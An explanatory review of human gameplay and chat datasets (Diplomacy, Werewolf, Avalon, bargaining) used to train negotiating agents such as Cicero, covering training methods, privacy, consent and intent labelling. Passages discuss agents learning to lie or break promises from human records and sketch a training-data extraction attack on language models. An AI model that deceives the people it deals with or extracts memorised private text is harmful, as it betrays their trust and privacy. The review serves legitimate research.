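# Human gameplay and dialogue datasets for training social-strategy agents

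## The games and the basic methods

Social-strategy agents are AI systems that play games in which success depends on whether other players trust them, cooperate with them or misread their plans. Many of these agents learn from game records, which are stored logs of individual games. Each record contains the positions, the moves, the outcome and, if these were saved, the players' messages or speech. A model can learn from enough of these records how people open the game, whom they attack and what they promise each other.

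For decades, programs for the board game Diplomacy used hand-written rules rather than datasets of human play, and those that negotiated used fixed codes for offers such as peace or an alliance. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. DipNet plays the version of the game without messages. Cicero, the agent in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), also negotiates, writing to the other players in English. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recorded about 18,800 sessions of the party game Werewolf, including the players' speech, and trained an agent on them.

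### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer created Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Seven players each run one European power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it owns, so a captured centre usually means one more unit for the attacker and one fewer for the victim. Whoever owns 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength.

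A game year has a spring turn, a fall turn, and a winter adjustment in which powers build or remove units. In spring and fall, a player gives each unit one of four orders: hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or (for fleets) convoy an army across water. All players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. If an attack drives a unit out of its province, a short retreat phase follows.

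The support order makes allies necessary. A unit attacking or defending alone has strength one, and on a tie nobody moves. But a second unit that could reach the contested province can add its strength to another unit's instead of moving. In the example of Paquette and colleagues, an army in Marseille supports an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, which then attacks with strength two. An attack on the supporting unit normally cancels the support. Players may support other players' units as well as their own. Most powers begin with three units and have neighbours on several sides, so a player who cannot get support from someone else tends to get stuck.

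In press Diplomacy, players arrange support from one another in private, two-person conversations before they write their orders. They can talk about anything, including this turn's moves, a truce, next year's plans, and whether Russia is trustworthy. Promises aren't binding, so a player can promise support and then order something else, and the other player finds out only when the orders are revealed. In no-press Diplomacy, players only submit orders, but they can still use them to signal. For example, a player can propose an alliance by ordering support for another player's unit, or propose a draw by trying to convoy a unit to Switzerland.

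About 60 per cent of the games in the DipNet collection ended in a draw rather than an outright win. Tournaments often stop at a fixed year and divide the points. Bakhtin and colleagues scored Cicero's games by giving each player a share proportional to the square of their number of centres. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, the squares are 256, 100 and 64, and the shares are roughly 61, 24 and 15 per cent. This rule gives the leader a disproportionate share, but the player in third place still has points to defend.

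### Werewolf, Avalon and bargaining games

In social deduction games such as Werewolf, a hidden minority deceives a majority that tries to identify its members through discussion and votes. Werewolf grew out of Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised. *CSP4SDG* (2025), a paper on inferring players' roles, notes that the rules still differ between communities.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu et al., 2023) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves and know each other. The other five are on the villagers' side, and each knows only their own role. At night, the werewolves secretly choose someone to kill, a villager called the Seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a werewolf, and a villager called the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. In the morning, everyone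 hears who died, if anyone did. The survivors then speak in turn and vote to eliminate one player. The villagers win once both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

The wolves have to lie convincingly to turn daytime votes against innocent players. A standard trick is to claim to be the Seer and report invented findings. Wu and colleagues recorded sessions of a nine-player version with three wolves, three plain villagers, a Seer, a Witch (who has one antidote and one poison) and a Hunter (who may shoot someone on leaving the game, unless the Witch's poison was the cause). Elimination does not by itself reveal a player's role, so the villagers may vote someone out without learning whether they removed a wolf.

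Don Eskridge's Avalon (2012) replaces the killing with missions. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) studies the five-player form, in which three players are loyal and two are spies who know each other. Players take turns proposing a mission team of two or three, and everyone votes openly on each proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure, and the mission fails if any of them chooses failure. The other players see how many members chose failure but not which ones. The loyal side wins after three successful missions and the spies after three failed ones. The spies also win if the players reject five proposals in a row within a round. One loyal player, Merlin, knows every role but has to hide this, because after three successful missions a spy called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is,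 and the spies win if the guess is correct.

Bargaining games are much smaller. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two people see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and must agree by chat who gets what. Each has private point values for the items, adding up to 10 for the whole pool, and the values overlap enough that the two cannot both get everything they want. If they give up, or enter different versions of what they agreed, both score zero. Related datasets cover haggling over a single price. *AgreeMate* (2024), for instance, uses more than 6,000 dialogues in which people play buyer and seller over real Craigslist advertisements.

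### What a game record contains

This invented excerpt from a Diplomacy record covers the fall turn of 1902, simplified to three powers with one army each. France has an army in Burgundy, Germany has one in Munich, a German supply centre, and Italy has one in Tyrolia. Burgundy and Tyrolia both border Munich. The log contains two messages before the orders. France asks Italy, "Will you support me from Tyrolia into Munich? I'll stay out of the Mediterranean." Italy replies, "Yes, you'll have it."

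| Power | Order as stored | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A BUR - MUN | Army in Burgundy moves to Munich | Fails, stays in Burgundy |
| Germany | A MUN H | Army in Munich holds | Stays in Munich |
| Italy | A TYR H | Army in Tyrolia holds | Stays in Tyrolia |

France's attack and Germany's defence each had strength one, so nothing moved. If Italy had entered the order "A TYR S A BUR - MUN", the attack would have had strength two, the German army would have had to retreat or disband, and France would have gained a centre.

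A full record has the same parts for all seven powers on every turn, and shows who owns each centre. The logs behind Cicero also include the time between messages and game settings such as turn length and whether the players were anonymous. Most games in the DipNet dataset come from press Diplomacy, but the dataset leaves out their messages, so a reader would see that Italy's army didn't move without knowing that anyone had expected it to.

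Even the full record doesn't show what the players privately intended. Italy's player may never have meant to help, or may have made the offer sincerely and later decided it was foolish. The player may also have just missed the deadline, since a unit that receives no order holds by default. All three explanations fit the log equally well, but an agent should learn something very different from each. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to know which plan lay behind each message, but the dataset did not include it, so they had to infer it with a model.

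The gap is narrower in the other games. A Werewolf record that includes the true roles shows that a wolf who claimed to be the Seer was lying. The dataset of Lewis and colleagues includes both players' point values, so one can check whether a player who argued hard for a hat had any use for it. These records still lack the players' reasoning. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a wolf announces that he is the Seer and suspects Player 8. He has privately concluded that Player 8 is the real Seer, and he hopes that two rival claims will confuse the villagers. A recording would contain only the announcement. In Diplomacy, the important falsehoods tend to be about future moves, and the record has no true answer to check them against.

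### Policies and how agents learn them

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. The situation must include only what the player can see. For example, a loyal Avalon player who does not know who the spies are must use the same probabilities under every assignment of roles that looks identical to that player. Serrino and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a strategy.

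For Diplomacy, such a rule is too long to write out as a list. Paquette and colleagues put the average at 26 possible orders per unit, so a power with ten units has roughly 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, combinations to choose from on a single turn. Researchers therefore use a neural network that takes in the situation and computes the probabilities. The methods below are different ways of adjusting that network.

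Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what the human did next in the recorded situation. The usual training objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the recorded situations and actions:

L = −log π(a|s)

where a is the action the human took. If the model gave France's move to Munich a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave it 0.05, the penalty is about 3. Training nudges the network towards smaller penalties. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the move was any good. The French attack above failed, and a model that learns by imitation will copy it as readily as a brilliant one, unless the researchers filter the records or tell the model how strong each player was.

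Supervised fine-tuning applies the same idea to a model that already has some general ability. It trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, each paired with the desired answer. For Cicero's dialogue, Bakhtin and colleagues started with a language model trained on internet text and trained it further to predict the messages in human Diplomacy games. The action is now the next word or fragment of a word, and the penalty is the same.

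Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of the right action. The agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more reward. Lewis and colleagues used a simple version for bargaining, in which they compared the agent's score after each completed negotiation with its running average. If the agent usually scored 6 and this time scored 8, the update made the words it had chosen more likely, while a score of 4 made them less likely. The update had a larger effect on words near the end of the conversation. This method can find tactics that no human in the records used, which makes it useful but is also a reason to monitor it.

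Long games make it harder to assign credit to individual decisions. A Diplomacy player may not learn until the game year 1908 whether an alliance made in 1902 was a good idea. A value function helps by estimating, from learned experience, how well a player will finally score from a given position. An agent can also use a value function to plan. It considers some candidate orders, uses policies to predict what the other players will do, and compares the estimated values of the resulting positions.

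Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. It can generate as many games as computing power allows, whereas the supply of human games is limited. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Go and chess programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero combined self-play with search and learned policies and value functions.

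### Why anyone needs the human records

In principle, a chess agent can learn from unlimited self-play without any human games. This is because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example. A player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. Comparable policies exist for every finite two-player zero-sum game, and certain self-play algorithms converge to them. In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage, such a policy is unbeatable in expectation, even against people whose play it was never trained on, though it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent.

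The guarantee disappears when players can gain by helping each other, partly for mathematical reasons. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method akin to self-play used in several strong poker programs, provably reaches a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player benefits by deviating alone) in two-player zero-sum games. Serrino and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to do so with more players. Even an equilibrium policy no longer protects the player using it, because in a seven-player game the other six may be following a different equilibrium, or none.

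The remaining problem is that self-play may not teach an agent the conventions people use. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work well, but a driver who has practised only with copies of themselves can't know which one the neighbours use. Diplomacy has many such conventions. The convoy to Switzerland offers a draw only because players read it that way, and copies of an agent could just as well settle on another signal, or on a norm about when to betray an ally that people would find outrageous. The problem is worse with free text, because the copies may attach any meaning to any string of words. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data is not guaranteed to produce an agent that does well with humans, even with infinite computing power. Results from no-press Diplomacy support their argument.

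Self-play can still succeed in games where theory doesn't guarantee that it will. DeepRole, the agent built by Serrino and colleagues, trained through self-play alone and outperformed human players at five-player Avalon, both as a teammate and as an opponent. The players couldn't talk, and Avalon's rules assign the teams, so there were probably fewer conventions for the agent to get wrong than in a game where people choose their allies and persuade them. Theory therefore leaves open how much an agent gains from records of human play and what else it learns from them, such as lying, so researchers have to test both game by game.

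## How records of human play are gathered, licensed and protected

Researchers can license logs from a gaming site, record games that people play in public or on television, or recruit people and stage the games themselves. Licensed logs can include tens of thousands of games, but researchers can't ask the players what they were thinking. Staging the games lets researchers ask players about their reasoning, but the staged datasets for Avalon and Mafia contain only a few dozen games each.

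### Logs from gaming sites

A site that hosts Diplomacy has to store every position, order and message to run the game, so the records already exist when researchers seek them. For DipNet, Paquette and colleagues combined 156,468 anonymised games. Of these, 105,266 were press games whose messages the dataset omits, and 33,279 were no-press games. Another 1,290 used public press, in which every message goes to all players, and 16,633 used non-standard maps.

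Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from the site webDiplomacy for the corpus behind Cicero. Of these, 40,408 include dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in total, or about 319 per game. The players were trying to gain territory, not performing for an experimenter, and if they lied, it was usually for that purpose.

Researchers can also find differences in large logs that they would miss in a small set. In the DipNet games, Turkey won outright 7.2 per cent of the time and Italy 3.6 per cent, a gap that would come to less than one win over 21 games.

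Because logs don't show what players intended, researchers have to add labels afterwards. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for eight tactics, such as apologising, reassuring and sharing information, in each message. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand. Their agreement averaged 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree. Paid crowd workers matched these expert labels much less well. A language model did better than the crowd workers when its prompt included instructions and examples, so the team used a model to label the webDiplomacy messages. However, the 128 test messages came from a different Diplomacy collection, so the reliability of the webDiplomacy labels depends on how similar the two collections are.

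### Public and televised games

People mostly play Werewolf and Avalon aloud, so a site that logs only votes and eliminations misses the arguments. Recordings such as those in FanLang-9, the Werewolf dataset of Wu and colleagues, preserve them. WereBench, a test for language models, draws on video of Werewolf games.

Public games are useful because the players are often experienced and a broadcast usually reveals everyone's role at some point, so researchers can check each claim against the truth. But players on television also have an audience to entertain. Someone may make a wild accusation because it's funny, and an agent that imitates the transcript will learn to use such accusations to win votes. Editors may also cut the dull stretch of discussion in which a player changed their mind.

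Transcribing speech creates further errors, especially when players interrupt each other or use the game's slang. In the Mandarin Avalon games in *InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), players used expressions such as *tiao pai* and *dui tiao*, whose meaning depends on the situation. A transcription system trained on few examples of these terms may well replace them with ordinary words that sound similar.

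Recordings are also hard to anonymise. A researcher can delete a television player's name from the transcript, but anyone who finds the episode can identify the player. The broadcaster may own the footage and be free to license it, but that doesn't settle whether the players would want a model trained on how they lie.

### Games staged with recruited players

For the dataset InMind-Avalon, Li, Li and colleagues recruited 73 experienced players and picked one of them at random as the subject. The subject took part in all 30 sessions, while the other players changed from game to game. The subject played in 25 sessions and, in the other five, took no action but reasoned aloud from the position of a chosen player. The players talked over online voice chat, with at most 30 seconds per turn, and the researchers transcribed everything, including hesitations.

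The subject also wrote down their beliefs and plans in each round and reflected on the game afterwards, producing 160 round-by-round notes and 30 summaries. Unlike the Diplomacy logs, these notes include details such as whom the player suspected and what they meant to achieve by an accusation. But they all come from one person, and three expert annotators sat with that person throughout and advised on how to write them. Having to explain their reasoning every round may also have changed how the subject played. The notes are therefore weak evidence about Avalon players in general, though they are good evidence of how this one coached player reasoned.

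Other staged sets record the discussion but not the private reasoning. *CSP4SDG* uses two of them, Avalon-NLU, which has 21 six-player games, and a Mafia set of 44 games played by crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The paper marks by hand the games in both sets in which a player on the good side made an explicitly false claim about their role. It describes both sets as too small for reliable fine-tuning and uses them only for testing. AvalonLogs, a public collection of 12,699 games, is large enough to train on, but it contains no dialogue, so an agent can't learn to talk from it.

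*It Takes Two to Lie* labels Diplomacy messages with players' own judgements of whether they were truthful. Few people would stop to give these judgements in an ordinary online game.

Short bargaining games are cheaper to repeat, and CraigslistBargain, the haggling dataset behind *AgreeMate*, contains thousands of dialogues. Other staged datasets include Deal or No Deal, which also records bargaining; CaSiNo, in which two people divide camping supplies; and Persuasion for Good, in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. A corpus of Settlers of Catan games, in which players bargain over resources by chat, falls somewhere between these short exercises and a full game of Diplomacy. The stakes in all of these are modest. A crowd worker who loses a negotiation over firewood doesn't have to face the same opponent again, so these records contain little about how trust builds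 or how people react when it breaks.

Payment also affects who takes part. A webDiplomacy forum thread, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, advertised roughly $15 an hour for games with five-minute turns, with a preference for people experienced in no-press or fast games. Appen handled the payments, and one user asked whether the company was still unable to contract with California residents. An administrative restriction like this can exclude a whole state's residents from a dataset.

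The table compares the main game corpora.

| Corpus | Route | Size | What it records | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Site logs | 156,468 games | Positions, orders and outcomes, without messages | None for intentions | Research summary and confidentiality agreement |
| WebDiplomacy corpus | Licensed site logs | 125,261 games, of which 40,408 have dialogue (12,901,662 messages) | Moves, outcomes, messages, timing and game settings | None for intentions; Cicero's developers calculated player ratings | Restricted, with access for approved researchers |
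| AvalonLogs | Game logs | 12,699 games with 5 to 10 players | Missions, votes and assassination choices, without dialogue | True roles | Public |
| Avalon-NLU | Staged | 21 six-player games | Dialogue, votes and missions | True roles; false role claims by good players, marked per game | Public |
| Mechanical Turk Mafia set | Staged | 44 games with 4 to 10 players | Dialogue, votes and night eliminations | True roles; false role claims by good players, marked per game | Public |
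| InMind-Avalon | Staged | 30 sessions | Transcribed speech, votes and missions | True roles; one player's notes on their own reasoning | Public |

### Who ends up in the records

Even a corpus of 12.9 million messages describes only the people who chose to play on webDiplomacy, under its rules. According to the site's *Rulebook*, it has well over 100,000 registered players and welcomes school groups, and some of its moderators first joined as students. The logs may therefore mix messages from a history class learning the game with those from a veteran of 500 games. Their goals may also differ, since a student whose teacher grades participation may send messages for reasons unrelated to winning.

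Bakhtin and colleagues accounted for differences in skill by calculating an Elo rating for each account, a score that rises after good results and counts a win over a strong opponent for more. They sorted the ratings into five bins of roughly equal size and gave the model the bin number along with each training message. The model could then learn English and the conventions of the game from everyone. When Cicero played, they set the rating to 5, the top fifth, so that it would imitate the style of the strongest players. This doesn't guarantee well-written messages, because a player can win many games while writing short, careless ones.

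Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model's messages varied in style and quality, and suspected that the uncurated data was the cause. The problem was worst for a player's first message of the game, when there was no earlier conversation to set the tone. They fixed it by adding examples written by Diplomacy experts to the model's input. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages generated with these examples 73 per cent of the time.

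More than one person may also play on the same account. webDiplomacy encourages players who will be away to let someone they trust log in and enter orders for them. The account's rating then reflects both people's decisions, and an alliance may weaken because a cautious friend took over for a week.

Players who abandon games cause a different problem. Their units hold by default, so an imitation model may wrongly learn that people tend to hold when they are losing. Leaving out abandoned games would remove many of these false examples, but also many positions in which someone was losing badly, and an agent needs to know how people behave in those too. More recent logs may also include moves made by bots. In *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, zultar announced the site's new bots and noted that they could easily substitute for players in no-press games. Anyone who collects later records has to separate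 out the bots' moves or risk training an agent to imitate bots instead of people.

The site's rules also affect which lies the records contain. Players may deceive each other about their plans. They may not falsely accuse someone of cheating to turn other players against them, or blame a software bug for orders they entered on purpose, because moderators then waste time investigating. Moderators also discourage deals based on anything outside the game. An agent trained on these logs will probably have met many broken promises about territory and far fewer of the forbidden lies, partly because the site bans those lies to save moderators' time and partly because of the players' own scruples.

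Time limits also matter. In Cicero's test league, each negotiation lasted five minutes and a game took about two hours. Li, Ng and colleagues note that a single round on online platforms can last 24 to 72 hours. Bakhtin and colleagues expected longer formats to be harder for Cicero because players negotiate in more detail when they have more time.

Cicero also exchanged about three times as many messages per game as the average player in its training data. It sent and received an average of 292 per game in the league. Games in the corpus averaged 319 messages in total, or roughly 90 sent or received by each of the seven players, if every message has one sender and one recipient. Part of the difference may come from games in the corpus in which most players barely wrote.

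Bakhtin and colleagues counted nine pronouns (the forms of "he", "she" and "they") in the WebDiplomacy corpus. Masculine forms made up 75 per cent and feminine forms 1 per cent, which leaves about 24 per cent for "they" and its variants. The counts don't establish how many women played, since players often didn't know each other's gender and may have used "he" by default. But Cicero learned this pattern and overused masculine pronouns, so it could misgender the people it was negotiating with.

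Models can also learn offensive language from the records. webDiplomacy bans sexual messages and overt racism or sexism, but allows players to be hostile and rude. Cicero's developers added filters for toxic messages, which caught most bad behaviour in their tests with people. Li, Ng and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models on messages from the site, did not systematically filter the data for abuse or bias and warned that their models might reproduce it.

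### Removing personal information

Game records can contain personal information. webDiplomacy forbids players to reveal each other's real-life details in messages, but players can still volunteer their own. Someone might sign off with "back at ten, putting the kids to bed", and over a three-month game, allies may talk about their jobs, their health or the other players they can't stand.

webDiplomacy started by de-identifying the accounts before it passed the data to Cicero's developers. This removes the direct connection to a username, but the developers could still tell which games belonged to the same account, since otherwise they couldn't have calculated its rating. Anyone with the data could therefore gather everything that one person wrote over several years. A city, a profession and a child's age might each fit thousands of people and together fit only one.

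The site then used software to replace personally identifiable information in the messages, such as names or contact details, with markers. Bakhtin and colleagues prevented Cicero from generating these markers in its own messages. During live games, the connection between Cicero and the site redacted incoming text in the same way, so if a human opponent typed a phone number, the agent did not receive it.

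To check the software, people redacted by hand 100 of the 40,408 games with dialogue. The software achieved 100 per cent recall on these games, meaning that it caught every item the human checkers had marked. If the 100 games were a random sample, the software could still have missed items in up to about 3 per cent of all games with dialogue, or roughly 1,200 games, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the developers kept adjusting the software until it passed on these same games, the result is weaker evidence about the rest. Recall also depends on what the checkers noticed. They would probably catch a surname but could easily miss an identifying detail such as "I run the only bakery in the village".

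High recall can damage the training data. Diplomacy players constantly write place names such as Paris, Marseille and Tunis, so software that removes every possible address could delete half of a military plan. Leaving all place names alone, however, will let some real home towns through. Precision, the share of deletions that really were personal information, would show how much useful text was lost.

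These precautions matter partly because a language model can memorise passages from its training data. In a training-data extraction attack, someone prompts the model many times, perhaps with the opening words of a likely message, and looks for continuations produced with unusually high confidence, some of which may be copies of real text. Bakhtin and colleagues cited this risk as a reason for taking particular care with the messages. Redaction reduces the harm, since the model can't memorise a phone number that was removed from its training data, but it does much less to protect a personal confession that contains no name.

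Withholding the messages doesn't remove the risk that they will be exposed. The public code for Cicero includes a way to download and decrypt the trained models, and someone who obtains the models can try to extract messages from them without access to the corpus. How much they could recover would have to be tested, and would depend on how often a passage appeared in training and how hard the attacker tried.

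### Who may use the records

The DipNet games contain no messages, but Paquette and colleagues did not let people download them freely. Researchers had to send a summary of their project and sign a confidentiality agreement. The contact address appears to belong to webDiplomacy's moderators, so the site probably kept some control over who received the data.

Meta licensed the WebDiplomacy corpus from the site. In their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that only they could use the messages, only for that research, and that the messages would not be released publicly. In its announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), Meta nevertheless invited other researchers to submit proposals for access to the data. The two policies can be compatible if every successful applicant accepted similar restrictions, but a player who read only the paper would have thought that nobody else would be given access.

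The corpus of webDiplomacy games used to train Cicero has since been used to train at least one more generation of negotiating models, for different institutions. In December 2025, Li, Ng and colleagues published a study of negotiation tactics that used about 4,000 games from the corpus, and thanked webDiplomacy for access. Daniel Fried, a co-author, had also worked on Cicero. The researchers selected 18,420 dialogue turns from phases in which a player went on to gain supply centres, and fine-tuned several language models on them to make the models negotiate more like successful humans. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency supported the work.

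In a note dated 2 June 2025 on webDiplomacy's *Donations* page, the site's developer explains that it has given redacted, anonymised messages to research organisations for AI training and research, under strict, time-limited non-disclosure agreements. The arrangement helps fund the site and pays for bots that can play press Diplomacy, including the two expensive graphics cards needed to run them.

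An agreement with a time limit can require an organisation to delete its copy of the messages when the term ends. A model trained on those messages keeps what it has learned unless the agreement also covers the model. A contract would protect players' privacy better if it covered both the messages and the model, and stated whether the organisation may release the model.

Under these restrictions, outsiders can inspect Cicero's code but can't retrain it from scratch, repeat the pronoun count or test the redaction on a larger sample, because they don't have the messages. Anyone who doubts a result from AvalonLogs or InMind-Avalon can check the records. Public release is easier to defend for those sets, as AvalonLogs has no conversations and the InMind players knew that researchers were collecting theirs. Making one paper easier to replicate would not justify releasing 12.9 million private messages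 to everyone. A more modest solution would be to let outside auditors run tests on the corpus under supervision and publish only the results.

### Whether the players agreed

Before the games, Li, Li and colleagues told the InMind players what the recordings were for, let them ask questions and obtained their consent. For the WebDiplomacy corpus, Bakhtin and colleagues report permission from the site. They asked individual players only for consent to publish those players' conversations with Cicero, and the public release of Cicero's games includes only conversations with people who agreed.

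webDiplomacy does notify its users that it takes part in AI research. Such a notice gives current players some warning, and those who object can stop writing messages there. It does nothing for someone who played for a year, moved on and never saw it. Nor is it obvious that a reader would take "research into AI" to include training a model on old private conversations, as opposed to, say, testing a bot against volunteers. The ten site rules in the *Rulebook* cover what players may write to each other and leave out what others may later do with it.

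The site's earlier promises complicate the case. For about two decades, webDiplomacy told players on its *Donations* page that it did not believe it right to "sell your private data to third parties". According to the 2025 note, the developer wrote this as a student, but now has a job, a family and a mortgage, and can no longer afford to maintain the site on the old terms. His position deserves sympathy, but players wrote their messages while the old promise was in force.

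Whether the site broke that promise depends on what counts as private data. The messages no longer carried usernames or any other identifying details that the software could detect, and the recipients had to keep them confidential. The players also got bots and a free site without advertisements in return. But they had written in private, two-person conversations, which were still private after redaction. Most people would object if a stranger read their letters, even with the names blacked out. On balance, the safeguards make serious harm to any one player unlikely, but relying on them is not the same as getting the players' consent.

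School groups use webDiplomacy, which advises teachers to monitor what students write, since teenagers who feel anonymous may say things they would not say in class. Teachers are supposed to keep class games private behind an invitation code, but students may join public games with strangers. Some messages in the corpus may therefore come from minors, and parents would normally have a say in how others use their children's data. Excluding school accounts and private games before licensing the logs would be a fairly easy precaution.

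Ordinary players' views on this are less clear. The forum posts about the bots and the paid tournament are favourable, and zultar thought the bots had put webDiplomacy several leaps ahead of its competitors. But these posts are announcements from people who helped organise the projects. They also concern playing against AI or being paid to play, and a player could enjoy both and still dislike having their old messages used to train a model.

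Asking every player for permission afterwards would be fairer, but it would shrink the corpus drastically. If half of all players agreed, independently of one another, both participants would have agreed in only a quarter of conversations. All seven players would have agreed in only about 0.8 per cent of games (0.5⁷), or roughly 300 of the 40,408. Cicero's dialogue model took as input a player's conversations with all six others, so much of this loss would apply to its training data. A site can avoid most of the problem for future games by asking for permission at registration and recording the answer with each account. For messages from people who left long ago, it can at best write to their old email addresses and decide how to treat those who don't reply.

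## Turning a game record into training examples

Imitation learning uses pairs of a situation and what a human did in it. A Diplomacy log is one long sequence of messages and orders, so researchers have to split it into these pairs and decide what to include in each situation. To train Cicero's dialogue model, which writes the agent's messages, Bakhtin and colleagues turned each message into one example. The model is trained to predict the message from a text describing roughly what its sender knew at the time. The text also includes the sender's plan, which the researchers had to infer because the log doesn't contain it.

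### What goes into an example

The supplement to the Cicero paper includes a hypothetical example with model-generated dialogue. In it, Turkey is writing to Austria in the fall of 1902. Turkey wants to move a fleet from the Aegean into the Ionian Sea, where Italy has a fleet. The message to predict begins "i want you to support me into the ION". The table lists the inputs.

| Input | What it contains | In the example |
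|---|---|---|
| Dialogue history | The sender's messages to and from all six other players so far | Turkey has told Austria its moves and asked for confirmation |
| Board | Every power's units and supply centres, and any possible retreats | Turkey has two armies and two fleets |
| Past orders | Every power's earlier orders, up to the previous movement turn | In spring, a Turkish fleet moved from Smyrna to the Aegean |
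| Draw votes | Who has voted for a draw, if this information is available | None listed |
| Game settings | Anonymity, turn length, scoring rule, whether draw votes are public | Anonymous, 24-hour turns, sum-of-squares scoring, public draw votes |
| Message details | Sender, current turn, seconds since the last message | Turkey, fall 1902, 6,225 seconds |
| Player rating | The sender's rating group, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
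| Intent | Planned orders for sender and recipient, up to and including the next movement turn | Turkey's fleet moves to the Ionian Sea, and Austria's fleet in Greece supports it |

The history covers all of Turkey's conversations because a promise to Italy may affect what Turkey is willing to tell Austria. It leaves out conversations between other players, which Turkey couldn't see. The time since the last message is useful because someone who has waited an hour and three quarters for an answer tends to write differently from someone replying within seconds. The turn length helps interpret that delay, since no one could wait that long within a five-minute turn.

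The model can process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a long game doesn't fit. In the Turkish example, part of the earlier conversation is already missing.

Some messages depend on facts missing from the model's inputs, such as when players discuss their personal lives, previous games or problems with the website. A model trained on these messages learns to make up similar remarks, as Cicero's dialogue model did. Bakhtin and colleagues responded by blocking roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

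The same messages also supply examples for Cicero's other models. One decides whether to write to a given player and is trained on the gaps between messages. If Turkey writes to Austria after 100 seconds of silence, the training target for Austria is 100 seconds. For the other five players, 100 seconds is only a lower bound, because Turkey hadn't written to them by then. The site hadn't recorded when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. In live games, the researchers used the model only to decide whether to send a message, and replaced its waiting times with a delay of at least 15 seconds.

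Classifiers for catching nonsense were trained to tell real messages from damaged copies. For instance, changing "Move to Paris this turn" to "Move to Picardy this turn" gives a fluent message that probably no longer fits the board.

### The player rating

During play there is no human sender whose rating could go into the input, so Bakhtin and colleagues set the rating to 5 to make the model imitate the top fifth of players. Training only on those players' messages would have given the model much less text from which to learn how people talk about a Diplomacy board.

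Strong players negotiate differently. The top 5 per cent sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. But the rating can't make the model better than the people it imitates, and setting it to 6 would achieve nothing because no training example has that rating.

### The plan missing from the log

A dialogue model with only these inputs would write what a strong player might plausibly say in Turkey's position, regardless of what the agent was about to do. It might offer Austria an alliance while the agent's planning component prepared an attack on Austria. Bakhtin and colleagues used intents to connect the dialogue to the agent's plans. They define a message's intent as the most likely orders of its sender and recipient, for this turn and several later ones, if no further dialogue follows the message. During play, the agent chooses the intent and the dialogue model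 writes a message based on it. The dialogue model therefore also has much less to learn about which moves are legal and sensible.

The researchers considered richer intents that would also specify other players' moves or the tone of a message. These would have been harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planning component to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model combinations unlike anything in its training data.

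With the intent included, the training penalty for one message is:

L = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Here yₖ is the k-th token of the human's message, x is the rest of the input and z is the intent. This is the usual imitation penalty, summed over the message's tokens. To calculate it, the researchers needed a z for nearly 12.9 million messages whose senders had not recorded one.

The players' final orders, which every log contains, are the obvious substitute for a record of the sender's intent, but a bad one when the sender lied. In the invented record from 1902, Italy promised to support France's attack on Munich and then held in Tyrolia. If the final orders served as the intent, the example would pair the plan "A TYR H" with the message "Yes, you'll have it". A model trained on many such pairs would learn to promise support when it planned to withhold it.

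Final orders can also be misleading labels when everyone is honest. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate their method with an exchange in which England, with a fleet in the North Sea, asks whether France wants support in Belgium. France says no, because its unit there is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. England's final order, to support the move to Holland, is a poor label for its opening question, because England didn't yet know about the move when it asked.

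If many labels are wrong in this way, the intent hardly helps predict the message, and the model learns to rely on it less. The planning component would then have little control over what the agent says.

### Inferring the plan from the conversation

To get better labels, the researchers trained a second model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from their conversations. Each training example paired the dialogue, board and other inputs from a whole turn with the orders entered at the end of it. They then used the model to estimate what the players would have ordered if the conversation had stopped earlier.

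The history for England's opening question ends immediately after the question. Nobody has mentioned Holland yet, so the intent model predicts that the North Sea fleet will support Belgium and that the French unit there will hold. When England writes "Alright i'll support you in" later in the same turn, the history includes France's answer, and the label changes to a supported attack on Holland.

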